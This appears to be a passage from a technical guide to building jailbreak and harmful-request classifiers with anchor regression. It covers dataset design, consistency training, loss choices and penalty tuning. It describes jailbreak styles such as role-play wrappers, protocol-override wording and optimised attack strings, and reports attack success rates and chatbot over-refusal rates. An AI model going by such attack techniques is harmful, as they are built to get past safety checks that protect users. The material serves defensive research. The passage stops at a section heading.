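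Finally, the developer should compare the spread of residuals within each source. In the *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* data, prediction errors differed between hospitals by far more than the penalty reduced them, so the hospitals with the largest errors were not necessarily those with the largest shifts. An attack source with an unusually wide spread may have careless labels or ambiguous requests, so the developer should inspect its prompts before attributing its errors to a new style of attack.

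## Building training data in which source does not determine the label

A source can pass all of these checks and still be useless as an anchor if every prompt in it has the same label. Many safety datasets have this flaw. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, 11 of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so any feature that identifies one of them also predicts the label. The anchor penalty cannot correct this and can make it slightly worse.

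### Two single-class sources

Take one harmful source and one benign source of equal size. Code harmful prompts as Y = 1 and benign ones as Y = −1, and let the anchor take the same two values, so that Y = A. The features follow

X = mA + η,

where m is half the difference between the sources' average features. The term η is the variation within a source, which has mean zero and covariance matrix Σ and is independent of A. The residual of a linear predictor is then

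Y − Xᵀb = (1 − mᵀb)A − ηᵀb.

The anchor predicts the first term and not the second, so the anchor loss is

bᵀΣb + γ(1 − mᵀb)².

Setting the gradient to zero gives Σb = γ(1 − mᵀb)m. The solution must be a multiple of Σ⁻¹m, and solving for the multiple yields

b = γΣ⁻¹m / (1 + γmᵀΣ⁻¹m).

The penalty strength γ appears only in a positive factor that multiplies the whole vector. Raising γ from 1 to 100 therefore multiplies every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking of prompts unchanged. If the developer sets the threshold to allow a fixed share of false alarms, the classifier makes the same decisions at every γ above 0. Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard rule for telling two groups apart, also has the direction Σ⁻¹m, so the classifier is in effect a source detector. Adding a ridge penalty λbᵀb to the loss, which keeps the coefficients small, only replaces Σ with Σ + λId, so the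 direction still does not depend on γ.

The guarantee holds, but for an unhelpful set of shifts. A covered shift moves the features by tm and the label by t, where t is at most √γ in size, so the style becomes more extreme and the label more harmful in a fixed proportion. Real labels are only 1 or −1, so no real prompt has a t larger than 1, and a γ above 1 guards against data that cannot occur. No value of γ covers the shift when an attacker puts a harmful request into plain language, because this separates style from label.

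Setting γ to 0 removes the differences between sources, but it also removes the label information from any single-class source, because subtracting the source's average label leaves only zeros. If every source is single-class, the loss reduces to bᵀΣb, which is minimised at b = 0, and the classifier gives every prompt the same score. If some sources contain both labels, only those sources provide information about harm, and the single-class sources just pull the coefficients towards zero.

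### Many single-class sources

With more than two sources, the direction of b can change with γ. Let yₑ be the label of source e and mₑ its average features, both measured from the overall average, and let Σ now be the average covariance within sources. Dividing the anchor loss by γ gives

avgₑ (yₑ − mₑᵀb)² + bᵀΣb / γ,

where avgₑ is an average over sources, weighted by size. This is a form of ridge regression on a dataset with one row per source. The variation within sources acts as the ridge penalty, and a larger γ weakens it, so the fit matches source-average labels to source-average features more and more closely. A large probe can usually match them exactly, using any mark that identifies a source, such as email formatting or a stock opening phrase.

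Single-class sources are less harmful when each style appears under both labels. Suppose a developer has one source of role-play jailbreaks and one of everyday questions, then adds one of harmless role-play fiction and one of harmful requests in plain wording. All four are single-class, but role-play no longer predicts the label. However, sources collected separately also differ in format, topic and period, and a classifier with many features can use those differences instead.

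### The crossed design

In a crossed design, every attack style appears with both harmful and benign requests. This is stricter than requiring both labels in every source, because a source could meet that requirement with harmful role-play and benign plain text. *When Benchmarks Lie* found that even among five datasets with both labels, accuracy fell by 12.5 percentage points when training excluded the test dataset.

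To see what crossing changes, let harmful intent and style act separately:

X = hY + sA + η.

Here A is now the style, equal to 1 for attack wording and −1 for plain wording, and the label Y is independent of it. The vectors h and s are the effects of intent and style on the features. The anchor loss becomes

(1 − hᵀb)² + bᵀΣb + γ(sᵀb)².

The penalty strength now multiplies only sᵀb, the effect of style on the score.

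Suppose one feature measures dangerous content and another measures role-play wording. Harmful intent raises the first by 1, so h = (1, 0). Attack style raises the second by 2 and also raises the first by 1, because the drama in a role-play prompt resembles danger, so s = (1, 2). Let Σ be the identity matrix. In single-class data, style and intent always occur together, so m = h + s = (2, 2). The table shows the average score of a harmful request after each kind of training. A score above 0 means the request is classified as harmful.

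| Penalty strength | Single-class data: attack style | Single-class data: plain style | Crossed data: attack style | Crossed data: plain style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| γ = 1 | 0.89 | −0.44 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| γ = 5 | 0.98 | −0.49 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| γ → ∞ | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

After single-class training, the average score for harmful requests in plain style falls on the benign side, and a larger γ moves it further in that direction. The mean squared error on these requests rises from 2.19 at γ = 1 to 2.33 at γ = 5. Crossing the data moves the average score to the harmful side, even with ordinary least squares. The penalty then closes most of the remaining gap between the two styles. By symmetry, benign requests in attack style get the opposite score to harmful requests in plain style, so false alarms follow the same pattern.

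A developer can build a crossed dataset as follows:

1. List harmful requests in plain language, covering the topics that the classifier should catch.
2. Write a benign lookalike for each one, with the same topic and form but a harmless aim. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote such counterparts by hand and placed both members of each pair in the same four role-play templates. The same people or model should write both members. Otherwise the author's habits reveal the label in every style, and a penalty on differences between styles cannot detect this.
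3. Draw a style at random for each pair and apply it to both members. Plain language should be one of the styles.
4. Label the finished prompts, and keep the ones that came out badly so that the style stays exogenous.
5. Record the style drawn, the pair, and the person or model that did the rewriting. The style is the anchor.
6. Keep both members of a pair on the same side of any split between training and test data.

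With S styles there are 2S cells, one for each combination of style and label. The number of prompts per cell depends on how precisely the developer wants to measure each style's mean residual. If labels are 0 and 1 and residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4, then 400 prompts in a style give a standard error of 0.02. Ten styles would need 20 cells of 200 prompts, or 4,000 prompts. These could come from 2,000 pairs that each appear in one style, or from 200 pairs that each appear in all ten. Reusing pairs across styles makes the comparison between styles more precise but gives the classifier far fewer topics to learn from. Either way, about half the prompts in every style are harmful, which is unlikely to match real traffic, so the developer should set the final threshold on more realistic data.

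Some attack styles are hard to combine with harmless requests. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) points out that not every goal can be combined coherently with every framing. Gibberish strings that software optimises to break a refusal are an extreme case. A model does not refuse a harmless request, so there is nothing to optimise, and the developer can only paste in a string found for a harmful one. Ordinary users almost never write such strings, so the style is good evidence of an attack. Pairing it with harmless requests in the training data would teach the classifier to ignore that evidence. Such styles are better left out of the penalty or given their own detector.

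### WildJailbreak and other public data

The closest public match is WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset that *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced for training chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Its training set has about 262,000 prompts in four parts:

| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Requests in attack style | 82,728 | 78,706 |

GPT-4 wrote the plain requests, including benign ones that share keywords or sensitive topics with harmful ones. GPT-4 and Mixtral then rewrote both the harmful and the benign requests using two to seven randomly chosen jailbreak tactics from real chat logs. One benign example asks why left-handed people face bias at work, but uses coded language and tells the chatbot to disregard its earlier protocols.

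The crossing is imperfect because the dataset's creators filtered the prompts after drawing the tactics. They discarded harmful rewrites that a classifier judged low-risk and benign rewrites that it did not, so a tactic that disguises harm well will lose more of its harmful prompts. They also describe thinning out common openings such as "Imagine" only among the harmful prompts, which could make those openings a sign of a benign prompt. The benign requests resemble the harmful ones as a group but are not paired with them one to one. Each prompt combines several tactics, so the anchor would need one indicator per tactic, which requires a record of the tactics drawn for each prompt.

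*WildTeaming at Scale* also tested training without the benign half. A 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained on all four parts complied with 1.7% of harmful attack-style prompts and refused 1.6% of benign ones. Training on the harmful parts alone lowered compliance with the harmful prompts to 0.2% but raised refusals of the benign ones to 54.4%. When trained on plain requests of both kinds and no attack styles, the chatbot complied with 57.5% of the harmful attack-style prompts. These differences are very large, though the benign figures come from only 250 test prompts and a chatbot's refusals are not the same as a classifier's labels. Training on 2,000 prompts already helped markedly, but the chatbot needed up to 60,000 to answer more than 95% of prompts satisfactorily.

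Developers should use WildJailbreak's training set for this purpose, because about nine in ten prompts in its evaluation set are harmful. The training set suits classifiers as well as chatbots. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) trained classifiers on 30,000 plain and 6,000 attack-style prompts from WildJailbreak and tested them on a split with 51.8% harmful prompts. That study also used WildGuardMix, which contains plain and attack-style prompts with both labels. Ai2, which released WildGuardMix, says it has 92,000 labelled examples in 13 risk categories.

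### Paired consistency training

If the developer uses each pair more than once, a crossed dataset built from a list of requests contains the same request in several styles. Consistency training uses such repeats to teach a model to respond to a wrapped request, such as one inside a role-play story, as it does to the plain version. For a classifier, the developer could penalise the squared difference between the scores for the two versions.

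Pairing catches errors that a source penalty misses. Suppose role-play raises the average score of benign requests from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers that of harmful ones from 0.9 to 0.6. With equal numbers of each, the average score is 0.5 in both styles, so the mean residual and the anchor penalty are both zero. The paired penalty is 0.09 for a typical request of either kind. However, pairing assumes that the wrapper does not change the correct label, whereas an anchor may influence the label.

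In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to chatbots. They wrapped each harmful request in several jailbreaks and kept the pairs in which a model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs, depending on the model. One version of the method trained the model to respond to the wrapped prompt with the refusal it gave to the plain one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, this cut the success rate of attacks on one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%. A second version matched the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its answers.

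The output version was safer but less helpful. Averaged over two benchmarks, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time, and the model answered 75.5% of benign prompts that look harmful. With activation matching, the figures were 38.1% and 88.3%. Every training pair was a harmful request, so jailbreak wording always came with a refusal. This pairing may explain part of the lost helpfulness. Irpan and colleagues partly blame their method of choosing settings and expect adding benign examples to reduce the problem.

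Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, used 100 harmful requests, each paired with jailbreak versions. The model answers a jailbreak version, and a frozen copy, given the plain request, computes how likely each word of that answer is. Training moves the model's word probabilities closer to the copy's. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacker against each defended model. The attacker succeeded on about 12% and 4% of unseen requests against two Qwen models trained with Irpan's output version, and on 0% and 1% with the new method. Irpan's output version also reduced a third model, gpt-oss-20b, to single-digit accuracy on three general benchmarks, while the new method preserved much more of its ability.

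Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, come closest to the present setting because they trained guard models. They generated paraphrases of chatbot responses and trained six guard models to score all versions of a response alike, without using harm labels. They then measured how often at least one paraphrase changed the verdict, separately for responses first rated unsafe, ambiguous and safe. For the larger Granite Guardian model, the unweighted average of these three rates fell from 27.9% to 9.1%, and accuracy on a separate benchmark rose from 80.8% to 82.9%.

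Consistency alone is a weak goal, since a classifier that calls everything safe is perfectly consistent. When Pinneri and Louizos used the average score of the paraphrases as the target, verdicts changed less often, but scores drifted towards "safe" and accuracy fell. They avoided the drift with a more cautious target that depends on how the scores are skewed.

Their gains carried over only partly to styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. For the larger Granite Guardian, the share of verdicts that changed fell from 20.0% to 16.7% among responses first rated confidently unsafe, but rose from 18.9% to 26.9% among those first rated confidently safe. Consistency training also depends on the model behaving well in the plain case. Irpan and colleagues warn that it can make a model consistently unsafe, and *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*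 (2026) cites evidence that it can worsen existing misalignment.

### Separating a prompt's goal from its framing

Farzam and colleagues use paired data to split a prompt's representation into one part for the goal and one for the framing. They asked GPT-4.1 to rewrite harmful and benign prompts, changing only the goal or only the framing. With plain versions added, this produced 6,269 prompts, which form 86,824 pairs with a shared goal and 89,419 pairs with a shared framing. The preprint does not include the full corpus.

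A small network then takes the activations of a frozen language model and outputs a goal vector and a framing vector. Training makes the goal vectors of two prompts more similar when the prompts share a goal, and does the same for framing vectors when they share a framing. Further terms discourage overlap between the two kinds of vector and require that the original activations be recoverable from them. The separation was partial. For Llama-3-8B, the goal explained 37% of the variance in the goal vector, and the framing explained 18%. In the framing vector, the framing explained 22% of the variance and the goal explained 18%.

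Farzam and colleagues built an attack detector on this network. It learns the usual range of framing vectors from about 1,200 benign prompts and flags prompts that fall outside it. On Qwen2.5-7B, its better version reached 94% accuracy, compared with 66% for an earlier detector based on activations. On Llama-3-8B, the same version reached only 76%, compared with 75% for the earlier detector.

The detector thus treats style as evidence of an attack, whereas a source penalty is meant to reduce the influence of style. The detector can flag a harmful goal it has never encountered, but it may also flag a novelist's harmless request in an odd framing. Training a harmful-request classifier on the goal vector would be closer to the purpose of anchor regression. The classifier could use the separation of goal from style on each new prompt without a source label, and the developer could still apply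 an anchor penalty to remove style information that leaks into the goal vector.

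## Fitting the anchor penalty to a harmful-request classifier

Once every training prompt has a recorded source, a developer can fit a linear probe with the anchor penalty by running ordinary least squares on slightly altered data. A probe that outputs probabilities needs a different kind of residual and an iterative fit. A developer can also add the penalty to the loss for a whole guard model, but most of the theory does not apply there.

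### Least squares for a linear probe

The language model stays frozen. The developer runs it on n training prompts, records the activations at one layer, and codes the labels as 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. The remaining steps follow Rothenhäusler and colleagues:

1. Standardise the features, then subtract the overall average from each feature and from the label. Store these values.
2. Encode the sources as dummy variables in a table A, with one column per source.
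3. Project onto the sources. The projection matrix is A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ. Multiplying by it replaces each prompt's features x and label y with the averages of its source, x̄ₑ and ȳₑ.
4. Compute the transformed data, x̃ = x + (√γ − 1)x̄ₑ and ỹ = y + (√γ − 1)ȳₑ.
5. Run ordinary least squares of ỹ on x̃.

The transformed residual of a prompt equals its ordinary residual plus (√γ − 1) times the mean residual of its source. This multiplies each source's mean residual by √γ, and its square by γ, but leaves the variation around the mean unchanged. Least squares on the transformed data therefore minimises the anchor loss. To score a new prompt, the developer standardises its activations with the stored values, applies the coefficients and adds back the average label, without transforming the prompt. Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that p-values and confidence intervals from this regression are not valid.

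A probe often has more features than training prompts, so it also needs ordinary regularisation, such as a ridge penalty or the lasso, which favours solutions with many coefficients at zero. With a ridge penalty of strength λ, the solution is

b = (C₁ + γC₂ + λId)⁻¹(c₁ + γc₂).

Here C₁ is the average covariance matrix of the features within sources, C₂ is the covariance matrix of the source averages, and c₁ and c₂ are the matching covariances between the features and the label. The developer can compute all four in one pass through the data, then try many values of γ and λ with little extra computation. To weight all sources equally, the developer computes each source's contribution separately, averages the contributions without weighting them by source size, and centres the data on the average of the source averages. The developer has to standardise the features before transforming them,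 because software that automatically standardises the transformed features will apply a stronger ridge penalty to the features that differ most between sources, and this effect will grow with γ.

The formula also makes it easy to add a source later. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a detector that could show when to add one. It compares the representations of incoming prompts with those of known attack sources and signals when the prompts no longer match any of them.

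### Score residuals and the probit loss

Least squares treats the label as a quantity, so a harmful prompt with label 1 and a score of 1.8 has a residual of −0.8, even though the classifier is right about it. A source full of blatant attacks can therefore have a large mean residual even if the classifier makes no mistakes on it.

Logistic and probit regression avoid this by converting the score f into a probability, but they cannot be fitted to the transformed data. Suppose half of all prompts are harmful, but 70% of those in one source are. With γ = 4, the transformation changes that source's centred labels from 0.5 and −0.5 to 0.7 and −0.3, which are no longer class labels. The developer has to add the penalty directly to the loss, which requires a residual defined for probabilities.

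Kook and colleagues use the score residual, where "score" is the statistical term for a derivative, not the classifier's output. The residual is the rate at which the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label) changes when a small constant is added to f, the model's output for a prompt. A positive residual means that f should be higher. For logistic regression, the score residual is the 0-or-1 label minus the predicted probability of harm.

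*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* uses probit regression instead, with labels y of 1 and −1. Its loss is

−Σ log Φ(yf) + ½(γ − 1)‖P_A r‖², with r = yφ(f)/Φ(yf).

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, φ is its density, and r is the score residual. With separate sources, ‖P_A r‖² is the sum over sources of each source's squared mean residual times its number of prompts. The penalty vanishes at γ = 1, which leaves ordinary probit regression. The score needs an intercept because a two-class label cannot be centred.

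The two kinds of residual differ most for confident mistakes. The table gives both for a harmful prompt.

| Score f | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic residual | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Probit residual | 0.06 | 0.80 | 2.37 | 4.23 |

The logistic residual never exceeds 1, so the penalty flattens out just where the classifier is most wrong. This can make the loss non-convex, which means that a search for the minimum may stop in the wrong place. For a single prompt, let q be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The second derivative of the logistic loss is then

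q(1 − q)[1 + (γ − 1)(2q − 3q²)].

With a logistic model, the second derivative of the loss for a single prompt becomes negative when γ is above 2 and q is close enough to 1. At γ = 4, this happens once q exceeds about 0.8. With probit, the residual keeps growing roughly in proportion to the score, as in squared error, and the loss for a single prompt remains convex. The intensive-care study chose probit for this reason.

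The study illustrates convexity with one observation, but the loss is not convex for every dataset. It is convex if each source has only one label, because all residuals in a source then have the same sign and curve in the same direction. In a source with both labels, the residuals of harmful and benign prompts curve in opposite directions. For example, if a source has one harmful and one benign prompt, both with f = 1, the loss curves downwards when only the harmful prompt's score varies and γ exceeds about 4.2. The crossed design puts both labels in every source, so its loss is not guaranteed to be convex.

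A sensible precaution is to fit the classifier at γ = 1, where the loss is convex, then raise γ in small steps, starting each fit from the previous solution. Kook and colleagues likewise start their gradient descent from the unpenalised fit. If different starting points still lead to different classifiers, least squares is safer because its anchor loss is convex at every γ.

Step size also needs care, because the penalty's gradient grows with γ. An early version of the intensive-care study's tree-based method used only first derivatives to set the predictions in each tree. It diverged whenever γ was 50 or more, even with very small steps. Using second derivatives fixed this.

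### What the penalty requires of each source

As γ grows, the fit pushes each source's mean residual towards zero. With logistic residuals, each source's average predicted probability of harm must then match its share of harmful prompts. If 90% of prompts are harmful in one source and 10% in another, a classifier whose predictions average 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second incurs no penalty. Probit residuals give confident mistakes extra weight, so the match is only approximate.

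Other methods aim to make the representations of all sources indistinguishable. In adversarial domain training, for instance, a second network is trained to predict the source from the representation, and the classifier is trained to prevent this. If the training succeeds completely, the classifier flags the same share q of prompts in both sources. It must then misclassify at least |0.9 − q| of the first source and |0.1 − q| of the second. These error rates add up to at least 0.8, so they average at least 40%.

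The anchor penalty avoids this loss of accuracy because it allows real differences in the rate of harm between sources. However, it can also reward a classifier for recognising the source, as it can with single-class sources. When the rates of harm are equal, as in the crossed design, the penalty gives no such reward, and requiring indistinguishable representations no longer forces errors. The anchor penalty is then the weaker requirement because it constrains only an average.

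### Small sources, minibatches and too many categories

The estimated mean residual of a small source is noisy, and squaring it turns the noise into a bias. For fixed coefficients, Londschien gives the expected value of the squared estimate as

μₑ² + σₑ²/nₑ,

where μₑ is the true mean residual, σₑ² is the variance within the source and nₑ is its number of prompts. The penalty therefore also acts on ordinary variation within sources, which it should leave alone. Londschien notes that with sources of equal weight, the effective penalty strength cannot exceed nₑ, however large γ is.

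The value for a finite γ follows from the same formula. The estimated variance within a source is on average σₑ²(1 − 1/nₑ), so with n prompts in every source, the ratio between the weights on the squared mean and the variance is

γn/(n + γ − 1).

| Prompts per source | γ = 5 | γ = 20 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 16.8 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 19.6 | 91.0 |

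One symptom is that the coefficients hardly change as γ rises past the size of the sources. Subtracting an estimate of the noise, σ̂ₑ²/(nₑ − 1), from each squared mean corrects the bias but can make the loss non-convex even for least squares. More prompts from the small sources are a better remedy. In the finite-sample bound of Rothenhäusler and colleagues for the lasso version, the excess error is of order

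s(log d + log k)/n_min,

where s is the number of nonzero coefficients, d the number of features, k the number of sources and n_min the size of the smallest source. Adding prompts to a source that is already large does not improve this bound.

Splitting the data into too many categories creates small sources. If every prompt has its own category, the projection returns each residual unchanged, so the loss is γ times the ordinary squared error and γ has no effect on the fit. Ten tools, twelve months and five languages give 600 combinations, many of them probably empty or nearly so. Using separate indicators for tool, month and language instead requires only 25 independent columns. The intensive-care study combined admission type, insurance and hospital ward additively like this within each dataset. The additive version penalises average differences between tools, months and languages, but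 not differences specific to one combination. A developer can also merge similar tools, as long as the grouping is based on their design or origin and not on the text or the classifier's mistakes.

Training on minibatches, which are small random subsets of the data, makes the problem worse. A source that supplies 1% of the prompts is missing from about 53% of random batches of 64. When it does appear, it often contributes a single prompt, and that prompt's residual is used as the source's mean residual. The limit on the effective penalty then depends on the number of prompts per source in the batch, not in the whole dataset.

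Londschien recommends including a fixed number of examples from each source in each batch. In the taxi-fare experiment, each batch contained 32 trips from each of 261 pickup zones, or 8,352 trips. With twelve attack sources, the same scheme would need only 384 prompts per batch. The taxi-fare network first trained for five passes through the data without the penalty, and the loss included the bias correction. Averaging the residuals over several batches is an alternative, but the older values become outdated as the network changes. A probe on stored activations avoids these problems because it can use all the data at once.

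### Interaction with ordinary regularisation

A probe with more features than prompts can usually match every training label exactly. The residuals and the anchor penalty are then all zero. The transformation in the least-squares version is reversible for any γ above 0, so the same coefficients fit the original and the transformed data perfectly. Without a ridge or lasso penalty, software that returns the smallest such coefficients will give the same probe at every γ. To detect this, the developer can compare mean residuals on fresh prompts from the training sources. If these means differ clearly between sources while the training residuals are near zero, the anchor penalty has had little effect.

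The best γ also depends on the strength of the ordinary regularisation penalty, λ. In the intensive-care study's linear models, making λ ten times larger reduced the best γ to about a tenth. The study found no explanation for this, and its tree-based models did not clearly show the same pattern. A developer should therefore choose γ and λ together.

Weak anchors instead make all the coefficients shrink towards zero as the penalty grows. Kook and colleagues saw this when they predicted Boston house prices with the town as the anchor, and they attribute it to towns having little effect on the features. If the average features are nearly the same in every source, the penalised part of the fit contains almost no information about the coefficients. In a probe, the scores would all move towards the overall rate of harm, so the developer should check whether the coefficients shrink together or change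 direction as γ increases.

### Guarantees for nonlinear classifiers

A probe on frozen activations is linear in those activations, although they are a nonlinear function of the text. The worst-case guarantee can therefore hold if activations, label and hidden causes together follow the linear structural model. Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, prove a result of this type for distributional robustness via invariant gradients, which extends anchor regression to changes in spread. They assume that some nonlinear function of the inputs follows a linear causal model together with the target. Their guarantee holds if the learned representation equals that function up to an invertible linear transformation plus a constant. This difference does not affect the guarantee because a linear predictor on one representation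 is also a linear predictor, with an intercept, on the other.

Sola and colleagues train an autoencoder designed to recover such a representation. Training a language model to predict text does not ensure that its activations meet the condition. Crossed data allow a partial check. In the linear model of the crossed design, moving from plain language to role-play shifts the average activations by the same vector for harmful and benign requests. If the two shifts clearly differ, the linear model is wrong for this layer. Even if the activations pass this check, a two-class label remains an approximation.

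The probit version has a weaker guarantee. Kook and colleagues prove that, in the limit of a large penalty, the mean score residual does not change with the anchor, provided that this mean is a linear function of the anchor. Separate sources meet this condition automatically, but the result then covers only new mixtures of known sources and does not limit the error on a new source. In their simulations with ordered categories, the penalty improved predictions when the test shift was larger than the training shifts and could make them worse when it was not. They also warn that extremely large shifts can push almost all labels into one category, which is most troublesome when there are only two categories.

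Training the whole guard model removes the fixed representation that the guarantee depends on. The network can also fit all its training labels, which makes the penalty ineffective. One compromise is to fine-tune the model as usual, freeze it, and refit only the last layer with the anchor penalty, using prompts held out from fine-tuning. The last layer is then a linear probe again, under the same assumptions about its inputs.

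The transformed-data shortcut also fails for nonlinear models. Schneider, Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz (2023), in *Anchor Data Augmentation*, point out that the transformed inputs and targets no longer follow the original relation. To correct this, they divide both by a factor that equals √γ when the groups are separate. At γ = 4, each new example is then halfway between the original and its group's average, which approximately preserves the relation if the groups are compact.

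The groups came from a clustering algorithm, not from recorded sources, and the tasks had numerical targets. The method reduced error by around 15% on two datasets, but many of its other gains were small. On an image dataset, error rose from 0.164 to 0.175. These results concern data augmentation, so they are not evidence that the anchor penalty works in neural networks.

Boosted trees have no comparable worst-case guarantee for finite γ. The intensive-care study cites only a preliminary result for the limit of infinite γ. Trees are still partly protected against extreme inputs, because their predictions stay constant outside the range of the training data, whereas a linear probe's score keeps growing.

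## Choosing the penalty strength and measuring its cost in accuracy

Raising the penalty strength γ above 1 usually lowers accuracy somewhat on familiar prompts and reduces errors when the attack sources shift. A developer can measure the loss before deployment, using data like the training set. The benefit depends on future attacks, so choosing γ also requires a forecast of them.

### The cost on familiar data

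Let b_γ be the coefficients fitted at penalty strength γ, so that b_1 is the least-squares solution. On fresh data from the training mixture, the extra squared error is

E[(Y − Xᵀb_γ)²] − E[(Y − Xᵀb_1)²] = (b_γ − b_1)ᵀ E[XXᵀ] (b_γ − b_1).

The residual of the penalised predictor is the least-squares residual minus Xᵀ(b_γ − b_1). The least-squares residual is uncorrelated with every feature, so squaring and averaging leaves no cross term. The penalised predictor's mean squared error therefore exceeds that of least squares by the average square of Xᵀ(b_γ − b_1).

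That average is the mean squared difference between the two classifiers' scores. It does not involve the labels, so a developer can estimate it from unlabelled prompts that resemble the training mixture. The formula is exact only for plain least squares. A ridge penalty leaves the residuals correlated with the features, and a probit classifier has a different loss. In those cases the developer should compare the two classifiers' errors on fresh labelled prompts.

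The accuracy loss is zero at γ = 1, never falls as γ rises above 1, and approaches an upper limit set by the limiting predictor. In the earlier example with one feature, E[X²] is 3, so the loss is 0.44 at γ = 5 and can never exceed 1.33. Near γ = 1 the coefficients change in proportion to γ − 1 and the loss grows with the square of that distance, so the first small increases in γ reduce accuracy very little.

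*Causal Regularization* (Kania and Wit, 2022) describes the same trade-off for a related method that compares two datasets and does not need an observed anchor. As the method's penalty grows, the error on the pooled data rises and the difference in error between the datasets shrinks.

A larger γ also makes the coefficients noisier, because the fit relies more on a few source averages. Londschien gives a formula for the sampling variance in a model with one feature, one confounder and a normally distributed anchor. For a given sample size, the variance is about 1.6 times that of least squares at γ = 5, and approaches 3.6 times that of least squares as γ grows. The formula above for lost accuracy leaves out this noise because it compares the coefficients that each method would reach with unlimited data.

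### A two-feature probe

A small probe shows what the penalty does to classification errors. Let Y be 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for benign ones, with both equally common. The source A is also 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the label, as in a crossed design. The probe has two features:

S = Y + ε_S,

F = A + Y + ε_F.

S measures the content of the request, and F measures its format, such as how elaborately the prompt sets a scene. Harmful prompts and prompts from source 1 both have more elaborate formats on average. The noise terms are independent standard normal variables.

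With weight s on S and weight f on F, the residual is

(1 − s − f)Y − fA − sε_S − fε_F,

and the anchor loss is

(1 − s − f)² + s² + f² + γf².

Setting both derivatives to zero gives

s = (1 + γ)/(3 + 2γ), f = 1/(3 + 2γ).

Least squares puts a weight of 0.40 on content and 0.20 on format, and at γ = 5 these become 0.46 and 0.08. As γ grows, the weight on format approaches zero, even though format contains information about harm. The extra squared error is 0.1 × [2(γ − 1)/(2γ + 3)]². This is 0.008 at γ = 2, 0.038 at γ = 5 and at most 0.1, compared with a least-squares error of 0.40.

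Suppose that the probe flags every prompt with a positive score. A harmful prompt whose source term in F is a then has a probability of

Φ((2 + γ + a)/√((1 + γ)² + 1))

of detection, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In the training mixture a is 1 or −1. Attackers now learn to write harmful requests in an unusually plain format that lowers the source term to −2, outside the range of the training sources. Benign prompts stay as they were.

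| Penalty strength | Accuracy on the training mixture | Harmful prompts detected after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 88.9% | 67.3% |
| γ = 2 | 88.6% | 73.6% |
| γ = 5 | 87.2% | 79.4% |
| γ → ∞ | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Raising γ from 1 to 2 lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points and recovers about 6 points of detection. Raising it from 5 to the limit lowers accuracy by 3.1 points and recovers 4.7 points of detection, so most of the accuracy loss from a very large γ comes with the smallest part of the detection gain.

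The worst-case guarantee does not explain all of this improvement. For γ = 5, the guarantee covers source terms of size up to √5, which includes −2. If harmful and benign prompts both shifted, the squared error would be 0.456, just under the guaranteed maximum of 0.462. But here only the harmful prompts shift, so the shift depends on the label, which violates the theorem's assumptions, and the squared error rises to 0.518, above the bound. The penalty still helps because a probe with less weight on format is less affected when format changes.

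### How often the shift must occur

The benefit also depends on the share of harmful prompts that use the new format. With the threshold at zero, the probe with γ = 5 detects more harmful prompts than least squares when that share exceeds 12%. The limiting probe detects more than the probe with γ = 5 only when the share exceeds 39%.

This comparison overstates the penalty's benefit, because the probe trained with γ = 5 also flags more benign prompts at that threshold (12.8%, compared with 11.1% for the other probe). If the developer adjusts both thresholds so that each probe flags 10% of benign prompts, γ = 5 is the better choice only when p exceeds 27%.

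For squared error, when shifts affect harmful and benign prompts alike, the average error over future data depends on the source terms only through their mean square. Minimising the anchor loss with γ equal to that mean square, measured relative to the training data, therefore minimises the average error. If a share p of prompts has a source term of −2 and the rest look like the training data, the best value is γ = 1 + 3p. A developer who expects the new format in a tenth of prompts would choose 1.3, while one who wants to limit the error on the shifted prompts themselves would choose 4 and accept a higher average error.

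Székely, Sippel and colleagues (2022), in *Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions*, measured both sides of the trade-off in climate simulations. They predicted the warming influence of carbon dioxide from temperature maps, with the strength of the sun as the anchor. The sun's strength varied by up to 6 watts per square metre in the training data and up to 25 in the test data, about four times as much, which calls for a γ of roughly 17 or more. They compared γ = 1 with γ = 100.

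| Typical error (root mean square, watts per square metre) | γ = 1 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sun unchanged | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Strong solar changes | 1.32 | 0.62 |

The penalty reduces overall squared error if more than about 5% of predictions come from the strongly shifted conditions. The gain is large because the shift was almost ideal for the method. The test data shifted in the same direction as the training data, but further, and the anchor was a physical quantity that the simulation controlled. New attack styles are unlikely to follow the pattern of old ones so closely.

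### False alarms at a fixed detection rate

Accuracy on a balanced test set understates how much the penalty degrades a deployed classifier, because most real prompts are benign. It is more useful to fix the share of familiar harmful prompts that the classifier must catch and count the resulting false alarms. The results below are for the two-feature probe, with the threshold set to catch 90% of harmful prompts from the training mixture.

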